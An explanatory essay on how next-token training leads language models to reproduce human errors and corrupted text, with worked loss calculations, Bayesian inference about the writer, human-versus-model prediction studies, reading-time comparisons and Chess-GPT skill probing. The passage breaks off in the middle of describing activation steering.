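# How language models trade off human-likeness, error and corrupted input in next-token prediction

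## What next-token training rewards

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers feed the model a huge collection of documents and adjust it to give high probability to whatever came next in each of them, a task called next-token prediction.

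People wrote most of those documents. They misspelled words, made arithmetic mistakes and repeated false claims, and faulty software later garbled some of the text or cut it off partway. The training procedure doesn't mark which passages are good. At some points in a text, the correct continuation, a common mistake and more garbled text are all possible. The mathematics of the training objective determines what an ideal model should do there, and two small calculations cover most of it, though real models don't follow the ideal exactly.

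Before large language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of printed English to measure how predictable the language is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) notes that developers now train large language models essentially to do well at this guessing game.

### Tokens, targets and the loss

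Models read text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss* models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that English tokens average four to five characters. At each position, the token the model has to predict is the target, and the tokens before it are the context. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where "I really like" is the context, "chocolate" is the target, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to "chocolate". The model makes a prediction at every position, so a document of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand predictions.

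During training, the context always holds the document's real tokens, even where the model would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing it from generation, when the model reads its own earlier output. As a result of teacher forcing, a misspelling in a training document is a target at one position and part of the context at later positions, so the model is trained both to predict errors and to predict what follows them.

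The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that occurred:

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, q is the model's probability for it, and N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 nats, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61. The term for a single token is called its surprisal, and the exponential of the average loss is called the perplexity.

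The formula refers only to the token that was actually there and has no term for truth, spelling or sense. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor. A coding scheme can store a token of probability q in about −log₂ q bits, so a model with a lower loss gives a smaller file. But the file has to unpack into the original document, typos included, so a compressor that silently corrected the spelling would lose part of the data.

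A model that has had only next-token training is a base model. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation of a document containing that question, which may be an answer or may be more questions. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to answer users. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, make a related distinction between language models and the products that companies build on them. The argument below is about base models until the end, where it returns to chat models.

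### Why the best predictor reproduces errors

Take one context that occurs many times in the training text, with different continuations. Write p(x) for the share of cases in which token x came next, and q(x) for the model's probability. The expected loss at that point splits in two:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, H(p), which measures how uncertain the next token is even for someone who knows the frequencies exactly. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, KL(p‖q), which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over all contexts splits the overall loss in the same way. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the two parts irreducible and reducible loss.

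Training can only change the reducible part of the loss. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model gives each token a probability equal to its frequency after that context in the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that this minimum depends only on the dataset.

Suppose a question appears in many documents, followed by the right answer in 70% of them, a common misconception in 25%, and garbled text in 5%. We can compare a model that matches these frequencies with one that assigns 98% probability to the right answer and 1% to each of the others.

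| What follows the question | Share of documents | Loss of the matching model (nats) | Loss of the 98/1/1 model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Misconception | 25% | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Garble | 5% | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| Weighted average | | 0.75 | 1.40 |

Most people would rather consult the second model. On the training objective it is much the worse of the two. It gains about a third of a nat in each document with the right answer, and loses more than three in each document with the misconception. The gap of 0.65 nats between the averages is the Kullback-Leibler divergence; the other 0.75 is the entropy of the text, and no model can get below it. A model that gave garble a probability of exactly zero would do worse still, because the first garbled document would make its loss infinite. (Treating garble as one outcome is a simplification. Real garble takes many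 forms, and a good predictor would spread the 5% thinly among them.)

The right answer is still the most likely continuation here, but only because most of the documents contain it. If the 70 and the 25 were swapped, the same objective would make the misconception the most likely continuation. The truth of an answer affects the prediction through how often people write that answer down. How often the misconception appears in generated text also depends partly on sampling settings such as temperature, which can shift the output toward the most likely token.

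Real base models come close to this ideal in their calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that tokens it rates at 70% turn up 70% of the time. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from four public model families, the loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%, so there was very little overconfidence to remove. But calibration is a weaker property than matching the frequencies in every context. As the same paper shows, a predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, even though it is nearly useless.

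### Four kinds of text

The example lumps together things that are worth separating.

Correct human text is what a competent writer meant to write. It doesn't have to be formal or dull, and it can include slang and unpopular opinions.

An ordinary error is a mistake that a person makes while writing, such as a misspelling, a wrong sum, or a false belief stated sincerely. These errors follow patterns, so a language model can learn which mistakes to expect and where. For example, people write "definately" much more often than "dxfinitely".

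Corrupted text has been damaged after it was written, or by a process separate from the writing. Some damage is regular. For example, a common decoding fault turns every curly apostrophe into the same three symbols, which a model can learn as easily as a spelling rule. Other damage is nearly random. If a fault replaces a character with one drawn at random from the 93 that Scheibner and colleagues kept for their measurements, even the best predictor has a loss of about 4.5 nats on that character.

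Truncated text is missing its beginning or end, though the remaining words may all be correct. Truncation results partly from the training setup. In the standard method that Cagnetta and colleagues describe, the corpus is one long sequence of documents, and each training example is a fixed-length segment of it. Many segments begin in the middle of a paragraph.

The boundaries between the four kinds are blurry. "Teh" may come from a hurried typist or from a script that swaps letters at random, and the loss is the same either way. The distinction still matters because the four kinds tend to come from different processes, which leave different traces in the surrounding text.

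All of them contribute to the entropy floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Researchers can only estimate that floor, and any model's loss is an upper bound on it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured rate of 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13, which is roughly in line with Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against model size and extended it to estimate a floor below the loss of any of their models. On recent web text, they put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, or a little under half a bit, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. This is only loosely comparable with Shannon's estimate because the texts differ. None of these figures isolates the share of the floor that comes from mistakes and damage.

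More context lowers the floor. Scheibner and colleagues ran four open models on web text and found that the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, although on poems it seemed to level off. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the uncertainty of a writing task into two parts. One comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a user's style preferences. No information could remove the other, because the "right" output is a matter of taste. Uncertainty about mistakes is largely of the first kind. Someone who knew that the writer of the next line was a careful editor would expect fewer mistakes, and a long enough context can reveal this.

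### Working out who is writing

A training corpus is a mixture of documents from many sources, and the model rarely gets a label saying which source produced the one in front of it. An ideal predictor then has to weigh the possibilities:

p(next token | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) · p(next token | context, s)

The sum runs over the possible sources s. Each source's prediction for the next token is weighted by the probability that the source produced the context. By Bayes' rule, this weight, p(s | context), is proportional to p(s), the source's share of the corpus, times p(context | s), the probability that the source would have written the text so far. Using the context in this way is source inference. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that real training corpora also contain text from automated processes with no intention behind it, so a source can be a spam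 generator or a broken decoder as well as a person.

Suppose 90% of writers misspell 1% of their words and the other 10%, the careless writers, misspell 20%. The chance that a text's first word is misspelled is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%. Careless writers account for 2.0 of those 2.9 percentage points, so if the first word is misspelled, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 69%. The chance that the second word is also misspelled is then 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.01, or 14.1%.

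One typo has made another about five times as likely, although in this toy world errors don't cause further errors. The first typo is only evidence about who is writing. A second misspelling straight after it would raise the chance for the next word to 19.6%, close to the careless writers' own rate, while ten correct words after it would bring the chance back down to 5.0%. Even at 14.1%, the correct spelling of any single word remains far more likely than a misspelling. But the expected number of errors in a page has risen, because a faithful continuation of a careless writer's page has many more errors than a faithful continuation of an editor's. Similarly, the 5% for garble in the first example was an average over all documents, and the ideal figure would be much higher on a page already full of broken characters.

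This view of language models has two main origins. One is *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish". Xie and colleagues proposed that each training document has a hidden property, a "latent concept", that stays the same throughout, and that good prediction requires inferring it. A biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. Their formula is the one above with concepts in place of sources. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

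They also proved a result about when the inference works, assuming that simple random processes called hidden Markov models generate the documents. The weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided that each example's evidence about the concept outweighs the confusion its odd format introduces. The condition is there because prompts differ from ordinary documents, such as biographies, which don't jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

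Andreas applied the idea to authors' beliefs. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of contributor in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each with ten propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B, and 36% fitted only type O, close to the one-third shares in the training data. The network had reproduced all three types, including the contradictory one, rather than averaging them into one voice. A linear classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for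 type A articles, 89% of the network's output was type A.

This is a toy example with three authors and almost no grammar. Andreas acknowledges that it is far from real models, which at the time could still contradict themselves within a paragraph. Whether large models infer something as diffuse as a writer's skill is a separate empirical question.

The mixture formula gives the probabilities that an ideal predictor would output. It doesn't describe how a network computes them, and nobody programs a list of writers into one. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people often confuse the objective that shaped a model with what the model computes inside. It gives an example from research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. To predict where a line of text will break, Claude represents the quantities involved as helical curves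 in a six-dimensional space, which no one would have guessed from the loss function.

Researchers disagree about how closely real models follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, cites evidence that these models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. The property means that a learner can't expect in advance to change its forecast in a particular direction. In the spelling example, the chance of an error starts at 2.9%. It falls to 2.6% after a correct first word and rises to 14.1% after a misspelled one, but the average of those two, weighted by how likely each first word was, is still 2.9%. A model could violate this property and still shift toward the careless writer after a typo, so the evidence casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the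 direction of the effect.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

A finite model only approximates the ideal predictor. In principle, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but show that training may fail to find the right predictor. They gave models a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node and asked them to write out the path to a stated goal. Teacher forcing always gave the model the correct earlier steps during training, so it could get every later step right by looking up which node came next. Only the first step required working out where each path led, and the models did not learn it. Two quite different architectures failed completely, even on graphs drawn in the same way as the training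 graphs.

A model can learn to use a connection between distant tokens only if its training data contain enough examples to distinguish the connection from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues derive from this a horizon beyond which earlier tokens do not help, and which moves further back as the training data grow. Their predictions of how fast the loss falls with more data matched results from small models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. A model inferring the source of a text can therefore use a revealing misspelling more easily if it is a few words back than if it is several pages back. Pretraining loss also does not fully determine how well a model makes such inferences. In experiments on synthetic text by Xie and colleagues, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with the same pretraining loss.

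The approximation is improving, and recently the improvement has been fast. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Evidently, the earlier models were not close to the lowest possible loss, at least on that code.

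The other departure is deliberate and comes after pretraining, when developers train chat models on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) looks at OpenAI's published losses and sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what was done after pretraining, but adds that a change of tokenizer between the two models may blur the comparison.

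Later training also changes which model counts as best. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives an answer one point if it is right and nothing otherwise. Under that scoring, on the question with the 70/25/5 split, the model that matches the documents would average 0.70 points when it samples from its own probabilities. The 98/1/1 model would average 0.98, even though its pretraining loss was almost twice as high.

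## Predicting human text compared with resembling a human reader

A language model can predict human text very well, including people's mistakes, without working the way a person does or having the same limits. Researchers have compared models with people by giving both the same prediction task, and by checking whether the words to which a model gives low probability are the ones that slow human readers down.

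### Whether human writers set a ceiling

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He was disputing a common argument that OpenAI's GPT models can't become more capable than the people they learn from, because they are trained to imitate human text and imitating people never takes abilities that people lack.

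One of his examples was a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "495,493, 641, 773". Writing this line is easy because the writer can pick 641 and 773, multiply them, and put the product first. A model processing the line from left to right gets 495,493 first and then has to give a high probability to 641. To do this reliably, it has to factor the number. Someone factoring it by trying primes in order, starting from 2, would succeed only on the 116th.

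A model that can predict only that a three-digit prime comes next, and so gives all 143 of them equal probability, has a loss of about 5 nats at that point. A model that can factor the number has almost no loss. If the list gave the primes first and the product last, the model would only need to multiply. Yudkowsky's point was that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has matched the writer's abilities. He didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

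The same gap exists in more ordinary text. A person can spend an hour writing a verse of rap and cross out the bad rhymes, while the model has to assign a probability to each word as it comes. There is also no reason to expect a human reader to predict well enough to reach the entropy floor.

A pseudonymous writer called janus had proposed a different picture, in which a model trained by prediction is a "simulator". Someone with a good predictive model of a physical system can simulate it by repeatedly computing the next state and feeding that state back in. A language model can likewise generate a token, add it to the context and predict again. The text may then follow a character such as a careful editor or a hurried typist, but the model is distinct from that character, just as the laws of physics are distinct from a falling rock. On this view, misspellings in the typist's text are weak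 evidence of how well the model can spell.

The two views agree more than their labels suggest. Janus also denied that the most capable author in the data sets the limit on a model's ability, and put the limit at whatever one could infer from all the texts together, while admitting that extracting this might be hard. The views differ on what to expect inside the model. Yudkowsky argued that predicting text is a different task from being human, so it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as humans do. Janus's simulator view focuses on the writers and situations behind the text the model is continuing. One commenter defended the plainer word "imitator" because it helps users guess what a model will get wrong. For example, a user who thinks of the model as an imitator can guess that it may fail to code an unusual variant of an obscure algorithm, since it has probably seen nothing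 similar.

Another commenter thought the comparison of difficulty was confused because tasks can only be compared at a stated level of performance. Human brains also make predictions, for instance about signals from the eyes, and predicting those signals perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. People predict what they see well enough to live, but they can't predict text as well as GPT-4, which wasn't built to predict visual signals. Yudkowsky agreed that a general claim about the two tasks would be false, but said he had meant only to rebut the argument for a ceiling.

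That rebuttal seems right, but it concerns the objective, and a model may not learn everything its objective rewards. Sceptics in the same discussion pointed out that real models are limited in size and data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models, for instance, never learned to choose the first step. How far a given model surpasses the writers of its training text is therefore an empirical question.

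### People and models at the same guessing game

The most direct comparison is now dated because it used models released between 2019 and 2021. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people and models predict the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They ran two experiments because people can easily name the most likely next token but can't write out a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens.

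In the simpler game, a player guessed the next token in a passage, saw the correct one, and then guessed the one after that. The score was top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens guessed correctly. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and others were members of a Facebook group. The researchers excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answer was a newline or another token that players could not enter.

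The players averaged 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript in which a group of 50 people reached 28% and GPT-2 reached 36%, so the result doesn't depend on one website or one group of players.

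Some of the gap came from the format, though. Models always work with tokens, while the players had to guess word fragments without having studied how words are split into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing awkward fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models know better than people do. They also checked whether the models had seen the passages before. On another large collection of text, GPT-J-6B predicted 57.9% of tokens correctly in the part it had trained on and 58.0% in the part it hadn't, so memorised passages can't explain much of the gap.

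Top-1 accuracy ignores most of what the loss measures. If a token has a one in ten chance of coming next, a predictor that gives it 10% is far better than one that gives it 0%, even though neither ranks it first. The harder experiment was therefore an attempt to estimate human perplexity. A player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, the actual one and one from GPT-2 small. The player then rated how likely one candidate was compared with the other, using one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. The results covered 1,640 comparisons.

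Ratios like these are enough to recover a probability. Write h(y | c) for the probability that a person gives to the true token y in context c, and r(x, y | c) for how likely the person thinks token x is relative to y. Then

h(y | c) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y | c)

where the sum includes y itself, with a ratio of 1. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought one wrong token half as likely as the true one and the other a quarter as likely. The sum would be 1.75, and the player's implied probability for the true token would be 1/1.75, or 57%. With 50,000 tokens this would take far too many questions, so the researchers asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small had suggested. They weighted the answers to correct for how often that model suggests each token.

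A player who knew that a machine had produced one of the candidates might try to spot the machine's choice. If that player thought GPT-2's suggestions looked just like real text, they would answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about their own expectations. The researchers adjusted the scoring so that the best strategy was to report the honest ratio, but they admit it is questionable whether people did so.

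By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The estimate has errors in both directions. The test used only 120 passages, with about ten suggestions from GPT-2 for each, and so few suggestions tend to make any predictor's perplexity look too low, including the players'. On the other hand, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the loss penalizes people who can't say whether a word is ten or fifty times likelier than another, even if they have a good sense of what comes next.

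Peer reviewers asked for further analyses, which led Roger to conclude that the original version had somewhat overstated the results. Unfamiliar tokens and coarse probability judgements explained a good deal of the human disadvantage. Roger no longer thought it clear that people were worse than GPT-2 small, but remained confident that they were much worse than the smallest base models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters. The published abstract accordingly names GPT-2 large and GPT-Neo-1.3B as the small models that beat people, although the paper's discussion still includes models the size of GPT-2 small.

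People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years, but nobody had trained that long at guessing tokens. Strong competitive players might well beat the averages reported here, though Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger models.

### Why a better predictor can be a worse writer

GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and the people who scored below these small models at next-token prediction could all write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign sensible probabilities to all the plausible ones. This includes predicting many details that don't affect coherence, such as which of several synonyms an author will use.

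Giving a small amount of probability to nonsense also adds little to the loss. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly except that, at each token, it gives 1% of its probability to continuations that no person would write. Its loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token, which would barely show in a comparison of perplexities. But a 500-token sample from the model has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one such token, which a reader would notice.

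Readers of an early version of the study disagreed about whether "superhuman at language modeling" was a fair description. One argued that a language model is a distribution over whole texts, and that the natural test is whether people can tell its articles from human ones. By that test, the models of 2022 were well below human level. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that if the goal is to sample from whatever people write, then by definition no system could surpass people. Shah added that the log probability of a long text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a model that beats people at predicting tokens also beats them at predicting whole existing texts.

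Both of them had a point. They were discussing two different abilities, and a score on one is poor evidence about the other.

### How prediction has improved since

The records OpenAI and Anthropic recently published contain no human scores, but they show how much base models have improved. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss on OpenAI's held-out code began falling faster in February 2026. Since then, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token has been rising by about 17% a year, compared with about 2% before.

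In December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposal to use it to set limits on AI development.

Sources disagree about what the sudden drop in OpenAI's curve means. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data. In *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous poster, gw (2026), offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline is partly catching up and may not last. The timing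 fits, since the curve bends near the release that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition, but this doesn't rule out other causes. gw presents the explanation only as the default that others should have to beat.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models with publicly released weights, or learned parameters, numbering from 8 billion to a trillion. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their base versions on three mixes of data (web text, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three mixes correlated strongly, so at least among open models, a base model that predicts code well usually predicts ordinary prose well too. The individual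 datasets agreed less consistently, so results from a single small one, like OpenAI's, deserve more caution.

The same study shows that loss captures only part of a model's usefulness. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a finished model's capability from its base model's perplexity and its release date. The measure of capability was an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the overall rate for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Later training and other methods account for this rise. Ivanov also gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

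### Do models find the same words surprising?

People generally read an unexpected word more slowly than an expected one. According to surprisal theory, the extra effort is proportional to the word's surprisal. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, found that reading times roughly followed this pattern across a very wide range of probabilities. If a model's surprisals predict how long people spend on each word, its predictions resemble human expectations in at least that respect.

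To test this, researchers first record reading times. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each new word; in eye-tracking, a camera measures how long their gaze stays on each word. The researchers then run a language model over the same text and compute the surprisal of every word. Long and rare words take longer to read anyway, so the researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading times from length, frequency and similar properties. They then add surprisal to the regression and measure how much its predictions improve. A larger improvement means the model fits human readers better.

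Among older and weaker models, those that predicted the next word better generally also fit human reading times better. Among large modern models, the relationship reverses. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, the latter ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people reading stories and eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials. Within each family, every reduction in perplexity came with a worse fit to the reading times.

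Oh and Schuler found that the larger models systematically underestimated how long people took to read names. For example, a large model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a minor politician. Given the first name, it can assign the surname a probability of one half, a surprisal of 0.7 nats. A reader who has barely heard of the person might give it one in a thousand, or 6.9 nats. If each nat of surprisal added 5 milliseconds to reading time, the model would underestimate the extra time by about 31 milliseconds. The numbers in this example are invented.

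A follow-up by Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) compared four model families on four sets of reading data and traced most of the effect to rare words. The mismatch between larger models and readers was greatest for the least frequent words, which the larger models predicted too well and smaller models predicted less accurately. This fits the guessing-game results, where removing fragments and rare names also brought people and models closer together. On this explanation, the larger models fit worse because they have more of the knowledge that helps predict text than human readers do.

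Memory for the preceding text offers another explanation. A model can draw on every word in its context, while a reader's memory of the exact wording fades within a sentence or two. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) limited models to the most recent words, and the models' surprisals then fitted reading times better. This makes human expectations look more like those of an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the few words before it. Readers may still remember the gist of the earlier text after they forget its wording.

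The two explanations are compatible, and Oh and Linzen (2025) combine them in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. They attribute the mismatch to models having better long-term memory than people for facts and training text, and better short-term memory for earlier words. They propose building models with more human-like limits on both kinds of memory, and argue that existing reading data are not sufficient to tell whether such models succeed.

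Reading times could be misleading because pressing a button or moving the eyes takes time for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) therefore compares surprisals from 17 models in three families with two sets of brain scans. Models that were better at predicting words again matched the human data less closely, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of reaction times.

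All of these comparisons used the model's final output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers and normally produce probabilities only from the last one. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) examined the earlier layers in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They converted each layer's internal state into next-word probabilities, as if the model stopped there, and compared the resulting surprisals with several human measures. Besides self-paced reading and gaze durations, these included response times in the Maze task, where people choose between the true next word and a wrong one, and the N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger for unexpected words.

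Probabilities from the internal layers of larger models fitted the human data at least as well as those from smaller models. So large models fit poorly at least partly because their predictions are taken from the final layer, after further layers have refined them beyond what people expect. Earlier layers tended to fit the fast measures of gaze best, while later ones were closer to the N400 and to the slower choices in the Maze task.

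This weakens the claim that larger models are simply less human-like, but it doesn't show that they read as people do. A larger model has more layers, so picking the best one gives it more chances to fit by luck. A strict comparison would choose the layer using one set of readers and test it on another. Different experiments are also needed to establish whether the models' wrong answers resemble people's, because a good match on reading times is little evidence either way.

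## How a model infers the skill of the writer

Researchers can't easily study in ordinary prose whether models infer a writer's skill, as an ideal predictor would, because there is no agreed measure of how good a sentence is. Chess is easier to study because people record games as text, which a language model can learn to predict, and chess programs much stronger than any person can evaluate every move. Players also have Elo ratings, which chess sites calculate from their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

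### What knowing the player is worth

Suppose half the players who reach a certain position are strong and half are weak, and only two moves are plausible, one good and one bad. Strong players choose the good move 90% of the time and weak players 50%. Without information about the player's strength, a model minimizes its average loss by assigning the good move a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.61 nats. With that information, it can assign 90% for strong players and 50% for weak ones, which reduces the average loss to 0.51 nats. This saves 0.10 nats on one move, and every game has more such moves.

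Earlier moves help to predict later ones. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the moves of people on Lichess, a free chess site. A small version given only the current position and both players' ratings predicted 54.0% of moves correctly. Adding the previous seven positions raised this to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions gave no further improvement.

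The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, so earlier positions should help a model predict a player's move mainly by showing what the player is like. They helped most for weak players, and less as ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple but erratic, so a bigger network adds little but information about the individual is useful. Earlier positions may also help by showing a plan under way.

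### Chess-GPT and its probes

Those networks received the ratings as an input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model would estimate skill without being given ratings. The Chess-GPT models are ordinary language models trained on 16 million Lichess games in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Each character is a token, and the only task is to predict the next one. The text includes no statement of the rules, the board position or the players' skill.

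Karvonen trained two models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and it scored 46% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the same setting. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't repeating memorised games.

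To find out what the models had learned, Karvonen used linear probes. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of those numbers to predict something the researcher already knows, such as which piece stands on a square. Because the probe can compute so little, accurate predictions on new games suggest that the network had already computed most of the answer.

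The board probes chose among 13 possibilities for each square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in white or black. They were right for 99.6% of squares in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights. The models also used this information. Karvonen picked a piece that a model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. After this edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, up from 40.5%.

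Skill was harder to detect. A probe that predicted White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average. A probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most of the players had similar ratings. Karvonen therefore tried a coarser task, distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller, compared with about 70% for untrained networks. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen acknowledges that such a probe might detect something that only correlates with skill.

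The board probes worked best in the middle and later layers, and the skill probe worked best in the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board and some possible moves in parallel with estimating skill, and then uses the skill estimate to help choose among those moves. A probe can't confirm this, because a network may contain information that doesn't affect its output.

### Random openings and the skill vector

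Karvonen also had the models play Stockfish from positions reached by 20 random moves. The larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the smaller model's from 49.6% to 15.7%. The models seem to have memorised ordinary chess and to understand little of it.

In a second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen proposes another explanation. Strong players don't open with 20 random moves, so a good predictor should expect the rest of the game to be weak too. On this view, the model can play better than it does, but it is trained to predict likely moves, and after such an opening the likely moves are bad. The skill probe's results fit this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But the probe has only two labels and was trained on real games, so its output on games that no person would play is weak evidence.

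Changing the model's estimate directly is a better test. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector, v. During play, Karvonen added a multiple of it to the activations x at several layers, a technique called steering:

x′ = x + αv

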